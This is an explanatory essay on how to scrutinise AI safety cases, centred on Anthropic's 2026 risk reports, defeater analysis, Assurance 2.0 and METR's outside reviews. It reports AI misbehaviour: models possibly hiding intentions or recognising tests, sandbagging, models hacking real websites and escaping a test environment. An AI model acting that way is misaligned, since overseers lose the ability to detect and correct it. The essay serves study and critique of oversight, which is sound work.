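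Suppose, for illustration, that Claims 2 and 5 each have a 10% chance of being false. If their failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. If both fail exactly when Claim 1 does, both fail 10% of the time, and the backup adds nothing. Anthropic gives its confidence in words ("unlikely", "somewhat unlikely"), so readers can't calculate the real figure from the report, but assuming independence would clearly understate it.

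Parts of the argument don't depend on Claim 1. Sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) and protections on the model's weights can block an action whether or not anyone detects the intention behind it. Under Claim 4, Anthropic also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. This argument still partly holds if Claim 1 fails, although hiding its intentions is one of the things the model would have to get right.

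Anthropic supports Claim 1 with tests in which its models did badly at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. But a model with strong covert abilities might also hide them from these tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be underestimating covert capabilities and lists this first among the section's four limitations.

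The number of pages spent on a claim gives little idea of how much it has to cover. Anthropic spends about nine pages on Claim 1, less than a page each on Claims 6 and 8, and about two on Claim 7. Yet Claim 7 has to cover every route to catastrophe that Anthropic's staff did not list.

In Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about sabotage had four claims, beginning with "prior expectations" (experience with earlier models and the incentives in training) and the alignment assessment. By August, Anthropic had moved most of that material to Claim 3, so critics who attacked "Claim 1" in February were disputing a different claim from the one that now has that number.

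### Another reader's version

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the same eight claims in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He also treats Claim 1 as central and points out that Anthropic concedes, late in the section, that many of its other claims would fail if the models had strong covert capabilities. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so.

He calls the sums and products an "accounting identity". They are true by definition but supply no evidence, and he doubts that anyone can measure the factors. The same caution applies to the map above, where all the evidence is in the numbered claims, though the neat branches might give the impression that Anthropic had established something by drawing them.

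His other objections are to particular boxes in the map. He rejects Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that is still unknown must already have escaped detection. In that case, Anthropic's world model would be badly wrong and its safeguards would be unlikely to work. This seems right, and it shows why a reader should judge each backup assuming that the first line of defence has failed. However, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely".

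Zvi also rejects Claim 7. He argues that Anthropic prepared specifically for the eight pathways, so its success with them is poor evidence about a ninth. He suggests it would be stronger evidence if the eight had been a held-out test set, meaning cases that Anthropic's staff had not thought about while designing their defences.

On the definitions, he asks what happens if the narrow context that triggers misbehaviour is "the model is confident that nobody is testing it". Such a model could be context-dependent by Anthropic's definition and yet misaligned almost everywhere outside the tests. Anthropic's argument would then have to rely on the weaker Claim 4 for much of the support it now gets from Claim 3.

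He also cites evidence against the monitoring. In one evaluation, he writes, models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review after OpenAI's troubles. Those models weren't necessarily hiding anything, which strengthens the evidence against the claim that Anthropic would notice. The evidence is less damaging to Claim 1 itself, since an overseer can miss something that nobody has concealed.

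Finally, Zvi uses the argument's structure to check Anthropic's risk rating. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low" and that it chose "low" out of caution. Zvi answers that Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" in Claim 8, and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic could reply that it meant "low" as an upper limit for that part. Neither side can settle this without definitions of the labels, which Zvi notes are missing. He would rate the risk as at least "low" and leans towards "medium".

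### The arithmetic of chains

If a conclusion needs five linked premises and a reader gives each a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true depends on how the premises are correlated.

If the premises are statistically independent, so that learning one is false doesn't change how likely the others are, the reader multiplies their probabilities: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 59%.

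A reader who doesn't know how the five premises relate, only that each is 90% likely to hold, can only put limits on the probability that all five hold. That probability is highest, at 90%, when the premises all fail in the same 10% of cases. It is lowest, at 50%, when no two fail together, because each then fails in a different 10% of cases.

A shared dependence, like the one on Claim 1, makes failures more likely to happen together. This strengthens a chain of linked premises by moving the figure towards 90%. It can also weaken backups elsewhere in the same safety argument, because backups are useful only if they fail at different times.

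Splitting a step into smaller ones can distort the result, even though it looks more careful. If a step has a 90% chance of holding and a reader divides it into five parts, giving each 90%, multiplying them gives only 59%. Each part would need about 98% to get back to 90%, and people tend to be reluctant to write down numbers that high. They also forget that each estimate should assume the earlier parts have held, which often makes the later parts much more likely.

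The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination, and a candidate who had survived the first four stages was plainly more likely to survive the fifth than one picked at the start.

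The error can favour either side. A critic can make a safety argument look hopeless by dividing its premises into more steps, and a developer can make a catastrophe look remote by dividing up the things a model must get right to cause it. Anthropic's argument under Claim 4 therefore needs the same scrutiny as a critic's. A developer can also leave out other routes that a model might take after failing at one step. It is sensible to split a step only where the parts have different evidence, and then to check that the estimate for the whole still seems reasonable.

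Even if the 59% is correct, it is only the probability that this particular argument works. If the system would still be safe in 80% of the cases in which some premise fails, perhaps because it is too weak to do much damage, its total chance of being safe is 59% plus 80% of the remaining 41%, or about 92%. Refuting a premise therefore removes a reason to believe that the system is safe, but does not by itself give a reason to believe that it is dangerous. Reviewers can reject much of an argument and still accept its conclusion, as METR's did in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, where they tentatively accepted "low" mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

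However, Zvi became slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading Anthropic's report, because he had expected better arguments. When a company has every reason to present its best case, a weak case is some evidence that no stronger one exists. How strong that evidence is depends on what the company had to leave out for security reasons and how hard it tried to make its case.

### Does mapping improve reasoning?

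Most of the research on argument mapping is on students learning critical thinking, so the baseline for judging it is how much critical thinking teaching of any kind helps. Researchers usually measure this as the gap between taught and untaught groups in standard deviations, the typical spread of scores. A large meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues (2015), covering learners from primary school to adulthood, found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations across all kinds of teaching. That would put the average taught student ahead of about 62% of untaught ones.

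Weaker study designs gave bigger gains. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary for teachers, breaks the average down:

| Design | Average gain | Results |
|---|---|---|
| One group, tested before and after | 0.39 | 363 |
| Comparison group, no random assignment | 0.33 | 361 |
| Random assignment | 0.30 | 128 |

Students who take a test twice may improve through practice or because they are a few months older, so some of the 0.39 gain probably didn't come from the teaching. It is also hard to tell what caused the gains in several mapping studies, which have no comparison group. In *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping*, Crudele and Raffaghelli tested one group of Italian university students three times over four days and found that they improved. The mapping may have helped, but the students may also have got used to the tests.

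David Hitchcock's review, *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, found small gains from traditional university courses and moderate gains from courses that added computer tutoring or writing practice. The largest gains came mainly from courses that concentrated on mapping arguments with software. Hitchcock also cites two meta-analyses suggesting that a unit taught by a specially trained instructor within an ordinary subject may work best.

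*Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (2018), by Simon Cullen, Judith Fan and colleagues, is one of the better controlled studies of argument mapping. Undergraduates spent a 12-week seminar mapping extracts from philosophy papers, with individual feedback every week. On logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test, they improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than comparison students. Graders who did not know which students had taken the seminar also marked the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher. The researchers did not assign students at random, so keener or more able students may have chosen the seminar. The design also does not separate the effect of the maps from the effects of the small classes and the feedback.

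Tim van Gelder, who helped devise a mapping course at the University of Melbourne, would say that nobody should try to separate the maps from the practice. In *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006), he complains that outside researchers keep testing his method without its most important ingredient, a great deal of practice, and then usually fail to find the gains. He may be right, just as piano lessons without practice would be a poor test of piano lessons. But his defence also makes it hard to test whether the maps themselves help. If mapping works only with many hours of good practice, the practice could be producing most of the gains. In a later chapter, *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015), he cites an earlier meta-analysis of 117 studies by Abrami's team, which found that gains varied widely and that the type of teaching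 made a considerable difference.

Readers of safety documents need to know whether drawing a map helps an expert find real flaws in a 186-page report that careful reading would miss, and whether two experts would draw roughly the same map. The student experiments measured neither. They measured whether students got better at general reasoning tests after weeks of training, and an evaluator at METR is already good at such tests.

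A simple experiment could test whether mapping an argument helps analysts find errors. Researchers could plant known errors in a risk report, including a hidden dependence like the one on Claim 1, and ask half of a group of analysts to map the argument while the others annotate the text for the same number of hours. They could count the planted errors each group found and the false alarms each raised, since looking for missing premises may lead analysts to report some that the argument never needed.

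## Defeaters: ways an argument for safety can fail

An argument map shows where a safety argument could fail, but a reader still has to find reasons to think it does fail. Philosophers who study justified belief call such a reason a defeater. Safety engineers have borrowed the term and developed methods for collecting defeaters, answering them, and recording the ones nobody could answer.

### Three kinds of defeater

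Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, who studied software safety at Carnegie Mellon University, sort defeaters into three kinds in *Eliminative Induction* (2013). Their example is the argument that an animal called Tweety can fly because it is a bird.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to think that the evidence is unreliable. Tweety is really a bat.
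- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, though correct, does not support the claim in this case. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a chick.

Bats can fly, so in the second case the argument has lost its only support and its conclusion is still true.

Suppose a developer argues that its model can't help anyone carry out a cyberattack, because it failed test tasks such as breaking into a practice network. Each kind of defeater would undermine a different part of this argument.

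| Kind | Example | What follows if the example is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | Police find that a gang used the model to break into a hospital's computers | The model can help with attacks |
| Undermining | A software fault stopped the model's commands from reaching the practice network | Nobody knows how well the model would have done |
| Undercutting | The testers gave the model no hacking software, which a real attacker would supply | The model did fail the tasks, but it might still help an attacker |

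The kind of defeater determines what the developer should do next. If a gang has already used the model, more testing won't help, and the developer has to change the model or its protections. If a software fault spoiled the test, the developer can run it again. If the testers left out the hacking software, repeating the test will give the same misleading result, so the developer needs a better test. Sandbagging is also an undercutting defeater, because the low score is accurate but doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

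The boundaries between these kinds of defeater depend partly on how a reader maps the argument. An objection to "a capable model would have passed" directly rebuts that premise if the map states it separately, but counts as undercutting if the map leaves it unstated. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) uses only two kinds and counts inadequate evidence as undercutting. The label matters little as long as the critic says which part of the argument the objection targets.

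### Safety cases and the people who write them

The most thorough arguments for safety are safety cases. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and other industries, including automotive and healthcare, later adopted them. A regulator sets a goal, and the company argues that its system meets it. The alternative is a fixed list of rules, which may not suit an unusual system.

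In a safety case, AI developers can argue that a model can't cause a given harm, that it could but safeguards would stop it, or that it could but can be trusted not to. Anthropic's August 2026 argument uses all three, though it relies heavily on Claim 1, that Anthropic's models lack strong covert capabilities.

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which affects what they look for. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares them to defence lawyers, whose one-sidedness does little damage as long as there is a prosecutor. The paper recommends three rounds of criticism, first by the team itself, then by colleagues who did not work on the case, and then by outsiders. For the first round it suggests checklists and pre-mortems, in which the team imagines that the case has failed and asks why. To show what outsiders can add,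 it cites a review of a missile defence system. The reviewers found a risk that the system would launch a missile inadvertently, and one participant attributed the discovery partly to their lack of bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

### Eliminative argumentation

In eliminative argumentation, which Goodenough's team developed from an idea of the philosopher Francis Bacon, people support a claim by collecting reasons to doubt it and trying to remove them, rather than by collecting evidence in its favour, as is usual. On this view, a successful test supports the claim only if someone can say which doubt it removes.

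Goodenough and colleagues work through the keypad of a medical device, where the claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous:

1. They ask what would show that the claim is false. Experts might find an ambiguous marking, or users might make errors because of one.
2. They offer evidence against each possibility. An expert review found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors.
3. They look for doubts about that evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or reviewed it badly. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, or the users or the conditions may have been untypical.
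4. They stop wherever a further doubt would no longer be credible. For instance, they take it as obvious that the review followed accepted practice.

The two doubts from the first step have become six narrower ones, and the team treats four of them as resolved. The other two are that the users may have been untypical and that the conditions may have been untypical. A reader could raise both about most tests of AI models, since the testers may work very differently from a determined criminal.

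### Why seven out of ten is not 70%

The team writes its result for the keypad as 4|6, which it reads as "four out of six", and warns that this "is not a fraction". For example, a reader who has resolved seven out of ten doubts about the claim that a model can't help with cyberattacks can't conclude from this that the claim is 70% likely to be true.

But the doubts may differ in importance. The seven resolved ones might concern small grading errors, while one of the remaining three is that the testers gave the model no hacking software. The share resolved also depends on how finely the reader divides the doubts. Splitting one resolved doubt into four raises it from seven out of ten (70%) to ten out of thirteen (about 77%) without any new evidence.

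The lowest and highest scores aren't probabilities either. Zero out of ten means that nobody has yet removed any of the listed doubts, perhaps because work has just started, and the claim may still be very likely true. Ten out of ten means that every listed doubt has been removed, but the score doesn't account for doubts that nobody listed. Goodenough and colleagues therefore take little interest in the total. They want the record to show which doubts remain, so that people can decide whether those deserve more work.

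### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield (City, University of London, and the consultancy Adelard) and John Rushby (SRI International) proposed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way to write safety cases. Its standard is indefeasibility, which means that a case's writers must have dealt with every doubt they know of and must be sure that no credible remaining doubt would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always survive, and the standard allows this if people have examined them and consciously accepted them.

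The work has three stages. The first is to write the positive argument, making each step as close to a logical deduction as possible. Suppose a developer claims that it could discover a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. It allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case, and one to shut the model down. The whole process takes seven days only if no time passes between the steps, so the argument must include that as a separate claim. A critic can then ask whether it is true.

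In the second stage, the authors and their critics look for defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe how to keep track of them:

1. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here".
2. That part now counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top.
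3. Someone investigates the doubt and writes a small argument confirming or refuting it. Critics can attack this argument too.
4. If the doubt turns out to be right, the developer changes the argument or the system. If it turns out to be wrong, the developer keeps the exchange on file for later readers who have the same worry.
5. If the doubt is right but the flaw is suitably insignificant, the developer can accept it openly as a residual risk.

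The accepted doubts are the subject of the third stage, in which someone has to judge whether the system is safe enough despite them.

A confirmed defeater shows that a claim is false only if it states the exact opposite of the claim. Otherwise, it leaves the claim without an adequate argument, though the claim may still be true. Bloomfield and colleagues let doubt spread only upwards through the argument. They say it could also reasonably spread downwards, since a mistake near the top may mean that everyone has been proving the wrong thing, and they admit that no rule for this is beyond dispute. Their aim is to direct attention to the parts that need work.

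These rules are stricter than companies' current practice. Anthropic admits that it may be underestimating covert capabilities, which casts doubt on Claim 1. Under Assurance 2.0, that doubt would leave Claims 2 to 5 unsupported, along with the conclusion that the risk is low. Anthropic has in effect accepted the doubt as residual, so it should give readers an argument that the doubt is too small to matter.

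The upward rule can also be too harsh. It counts a claim as supported only if everything directly beneath it is supported, so if a claim rests on two independent reasons and one fails, the claim fails too, even if the other reason would have been enough. The software that Bloomfield's team uses assumes that each step is sound until someone objects. A case that experts have attacked for months and one that nobody has read could therefore look equally complete to a reader who doesn't check the file of past objections. When someone accepts a residual risk, the software treats the doubt as false and stops counting the claims above it as unsupported. This option deserves the most scrutiny, because a developer allowed to accept doubts about its own case can make any case appear complete.

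Assurance 2.0 partly guards against this with the countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe, which the developer can assign to a separate team. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. They also warn that a wholly independent team may raise doubts unrelated to the original argument. Outside critics of AI companies often run the same risk because they can't see the whole case.

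### Putting numbers on a cyber safety case

Barrett's team, in an Arcadia Impact programme, applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for a cyber safety case, written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The template's main claim is that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It divides this into two claims, that the model would not help attackers use known kinds of attack and that it poses no risk of new kinds. For the second claim, the template relies on watching for new attacks after release, because nobody can test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of.

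The seven-day claim above comes from the team's expanded version of this part, which attaches two defeaters to it. One is that new kinds of attack have gone unnoticed for weeks. The other is that executives under pressure might not follow the emergency shutdown procedure, even if it worked well in a drill. These details are hypothetical, but a real case would have to include details like them.

To estimate how likely each defeater was to be right, the team adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise. Barrett and colleagues lacked the time and access to recruit human experts, so they had 50 copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini play 40 roles, such as a futurist and a macroeconomist. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if their answers came close enough together. The researchers ran the whole procedure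 ten times on eight defeaters from the template:

| Defeater | Average estimate that it is right |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data sets undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores hide real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
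| Evaluators can't see how others have enhanced the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning (extra training) | 19% |

Barrett and colleagues stress that the template is unfinished and that further work would remove or reduce most of these doubts. They see the small variation between runs as a strength because another group could reproduce the figures, but ten runs of one model show only that the model is consistent with itself. Fifty copies with different job titles are also much less independent than fifty people. Seven of the eight estimates fall within 11 percentage points of each other, so they do little to separate serious doubts from minor ones. The exception is scheming, which is central to Anthropic's argument in 2026, and the model that rated it unlikely was trained on data ending in October 2023.

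The researchers first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its stated probabilities matched more closely how often the events happened. This is some evidence that the panel can forecast, but every question in the test had a definite answer. A safety case often needs estimates that nobody can check afterwards, such as the probability that "evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks".

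The team then calculated confidence in the whole seven-day fragment from made-up confidences of between 60% and 90% in its seven parts. Multiplying them gives about 17%. Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts total 150%, so the result is zero. To reach 95% confidence in this fragment by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

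The cautious method gives the lower limit described earlier for chains of premises, which is reached when no two parts fail together. Barrett and colleagues write that the limit is exact when the doubts are independent, but that is a slip, because independent doubts give the 17%.

The team found these numbers hard to justify for several reasons. Some depend on judgements for which there are almost no data, such as whether a company would really withdraw a profitable model. The parts of the fragment also aren't independent, because the same staff and budget may serve both monitoring and shutdown. Finally, both methods lower the total for every extra claim that carries any doubt, so an author can get a better score by leaving claims out.

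Practitioners are also sceptical of numerical methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed them negatively and one positively. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who altered the worked examples in 12 earlier proposals for such methods and found that all of them could produce implausible results.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), who set out the method in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, advise using the numbers only to compare versions of an argument or to see where more work would help most. Barrett's team agrees, but found that trying to produce the numbers improved the safety case. The team also suggests putting the probability in the claim. "The chance of cyber harm above a stated sum is no more than 1%" is harder to argue for than "the risk is acceptable", but everyone would know what the developer had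 committed to showing.

Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk of a residual doubt before accepting it. If the doubt is that monitors might miss a new kind of attack, the assessor would have to estimate the likelihood and harm of something nobody has described, and calculation can't solve that problem. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, which means showing that society could absorb the harm and recover. That would be a very different argument from the claim that the model can't cause the harm.

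### Which doubt to examine first

A team with forty open doubts can't investigate them all at once, so Barrett and colleagues propose an order. Doubts about the logic of the argument come first, because a broken step makes the evidence beneath it irrelevant. Next come doubts that would force large changes to the system or the case, since those changes could waste work already done on other parts. The team ranks the remaining doubts with a score:

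Score = (probability that the doubt is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort

In this simple version every factor has equal weight. The team's made-up figures give (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.38 for the doubt about undetected attacks and (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85 for the doubt about the shutdown procedure, so the team would look at undetected attacks first.

The general order is sensible, but because the formula adds probability to impact, a likely but trivial doubt can outrank an unlikely but serious one. If two doubts take equal effort, one with a 90% chance of being right and an impact of 0.01 ranks above one with a 30% chance and an impact of 0.40. Barrett and colleagues note that impact was about ten times smaller than probability in their example, and recommend testing different weights. A team short of time could probably skip the formula and ask which doubt would do the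 most damage if it were right.

### Defeater Cards

Whatever order people choose, they need to record what they found. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, complain that published defeaters are often too vague to use and amount to "Unless it doesn't work". They drew 16 requirements for good records from 46 papers and turned them into a one-page form built on six questions. It also has space for a version number, a date, and whether the doubt is open, mitigated or residual. For the missing hacking software in the test above, a card might look like this:

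| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does it challenge? | The step from "the model failed the tasks" to "the model can't help attackers" |
| Why does it matter? | The argument assumes that better software would make little difference |
| Who raised it? | An outside security tester |
| When does it arise? | Before release, and again whenever better software appears |
| Where does it apply? | To tasks on networks, but not to writing fraudulent emails |
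| How can the developer respond? | By repeating the test with the software; attackers may still have better software than the testers |

The paper's examples come from other fields. One card is about a drone that combines several sensors to spot nearby aircraft. The argument depended on the combination making detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. The listed remedy is to stop the camera pointing too close to the sun, which may help with glare but doesn't address calibration. Filling in the form did not prevent this mismatch, but readers can see it by comparing the "why" and "how" entries.

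Gohar and colleagues published further cards for others to reuse, but they have not tested the form on users, so it is unclear whether it helps reviewers find more faults or mainly gives them more to fill in. For outside readers of AI companies' documents, the form's most useful question is probably "when", because a doubt that was minor for one model can become serious for the next. An outsider who keeps dated cards can check whether a company's new report answers the old doubts or drops them without comment.

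### Language models as critics

Several researchers have studied whether language models could find defeaters. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues (2023) asked the model 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to test whether it knew the notation and could invent sample defeaters. Two specialists graded the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. The model did best on the structure of the notation and worst on its meaning. The team left finding defeaters in a real safety case for later work.

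*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter, Lutz and Cohen, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group as Defeater Cards, tried something closer to that. It tested how well GPT-3.5 could identify defeaters in two case studies without seeing any examples first. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are several generations old, so neither study is a good guide to what current models would find.

Developers have started using models for this work themselves. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review by one of the company's own models. Such a review is useful when it points out errors, because people can check whether they are real. It is less reassuring when it finds nothing wrong, because the report argues partly that Anthropic's models are not hiding bad intentions, and a model that was hiding them would have a reason to approve that argument. A model from another developer, or several models with different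 training, would give a more independent review.

### When to stop doubting

A critic can always think of another doubt, which can make a safety case seem impossible to finish. Goodenough and colleagues admit that this disturbs most people who encounter their method. They reply that every safety argument is open to revision, and that their method only makes visible a decision all engineers make, including those who have never heard of defeaters, when they judge that they have looked hard enough.

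The reply is convincing for keypads because engineers have a long record of how people misuse them and can recognise a far-fetched doubt. Assurance 2.0 also relies on people's ability to judge which doubts are "credible". People have much less experience of how advanced AI fails. Before July 2026, many reviewers might have thought it far-fetched that models would escape from a test environment and break into another company. A developer whose experts can't reliably judge which doubts are credible should keep examining doubts for longer than an engineer would, and should say who decided to stop.

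### Padding the list

A company could raise many weak objections to its own safety argument, refute them all, and present the result as rigorous scrutiny. Gohar and colleagues call this "defeater hacking" and concede that their cards do not prevent it. It is most misleading to readers who look at the proportion of doubts resolved. If a company has resolved seven of ten doubts, adding and resolving ten easy ones raises the count to seventeen of twenty, while the same three problems remain open.

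Counting only the open doubts removes this reward, but padding could also work by making readers more confident each time the company refutes an objection. Barrett and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether refuting a doubt raises confidence above its original level or only restores what the doubt took away. The answer seems to depend on the doubt. A reader who had already allowed for the possibility that the testers gave the model no hacking software should become more confident on learning that they did. But refuting a contrived objection that nobody had worried about should change nothing.

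### Reviewers who disagree

Safety cases in established industries contain many faults. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and judged the frequency of fallacies in them to be significant. If two competent reviewers list different faults in the same case, a developer may dismiss the review method as subjective.

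Two reviewers can list different faults in the same safety case and both be correct, and the overlap between their lists helps estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds ten real faults, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's ten, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found about 40% of all the faults, the case contains about twenty. The two lists together cover fourteen, so about six remain unfound. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

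The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. But both reviewers tend to notice the obvious faults, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Someone also has to remove false alarms and decide when two complaints describe the same fault. Even so, a small overlap between the reviewers' lists is a good reason to bring in a third reviewer. Outsiders could try this on AI companies' documents wherever reviewers publish itemised criticisms, as METR has done.

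### What AI developers left behind

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, say that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the practice. Engineers start a safety case early in a system's design, base it on a systematic search for hazards, and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly consider whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and that crash-free tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

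They also identify smaller problems, some of them in the template that Barrett's team used. The template cites evidence for its claim about new kinds of attack without explaining why the evidence supports it. Barrett's team filled this gap with the seven-day fragment. Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the method's record in other industries, but they can't rely on that record if they leave out the practices behind it.

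AI safety cases have good reason to rely more on tests than aviation does. Engineers know from physics why an engine part should hold, whereas nobody designs a large model's abilities one by one, and developers often discover them by testing. AI researchers could therefore call the comparison with engines unfair, but a safety case still needs to start before release day. One that started on release day would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

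Developers have partly moved in the direction Feakins and colleagues want. Anthropic's regular risk reports make it easier to see whether a doubt has gone unresolved from one model to the next, and the August report also covers an internal model. The reports don't show whether anyone looked for hazards before training began, when it is easiest to change course.

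## Outside reviews of published risk arguments

METR, the nonprofit that compared twelve companies' frameworks, reviewed five of Anthropic's risk arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. Its reviewers look for reasons to doubt a developer's claims and judge how much each doubt matters. This is defeater analysis in practice, although they call the doubts "issues". All five times, they agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low or very low, but they were often much less satisfied with the reasons Anthropic gave.

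### How METR grades an argument

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind as a trial run, in case its policy later required such reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low, though not quite negligible, risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

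In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers picked out Anthropic's major claims and judged each in three ways:

- **Analytical rigour.** Does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic realistic about how strong its evidence is?
- **Adequacy of information.** Did Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily have cleared something up by sharing more?
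- **Agreement.** Does METR believe the claim, on evidence from Anthropic's report or from anywhere else?

They also grade each issue by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about some claim but does not change the key conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion.

METR's main objections in 2025 were about concealment. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to be hiding bad motives, because it would have had to work out how to hide them without ever reasoning about it in writing. METR answered that a model might learn in training never to write such thoughts down, without any planning. It might also learn to recognise tests without mentioning it, in which case its good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. METR rated both issues as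 significant but still mostly accepted Anthropic's claims, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

The reviewers also listed the assumptions they expected their assessment to depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned whether Anthropic had trained the model directly on its written reasoning, since a model penalised for writing suspicious things may learn to stop writing them. Anthropic first indicated that any training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public text could not have found this error, because the people who wrote the text did not know about it.

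METR had less success in checking the answers independently. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had interviewed only one by the time of publication. That employee's account was consistent with Anthropic's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used for Opus 4 exceeded that used for earlier models.

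An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. In between, Anthropic fixed many of the problems and METR added some new ones to its list. The fixes improved the report, but they make the published count a poor measure of the original argument. A company that corrected a dozen faults after a reviewer pointed them out can end up with the same count as a company that made few to begin with.

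In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. Its main doubt was again whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. The reviewers knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they thought there might be more. METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

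### Sixteen people and one question

METR's May 2026 review shows most clearly that a reviewer's judgment of a conclusion can differ from its judgment of the argument for it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on automated research and development (R&D), which covers the danger that a model could do scientific research without people, including research that leads to weapons or to much more powerful AI. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of the company's entry-level researchers. From this it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research, in any field, was very low.

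A developer would normally support the first step with tests. But Opus 4.6 had already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model lacked the ability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

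Five of the 16 participants did not at first put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never answered the question directly. According to METR, it would have been more accurate to say that one participant did not answer and that the other fifteen, after the follow-ups, put the chance below 50%.

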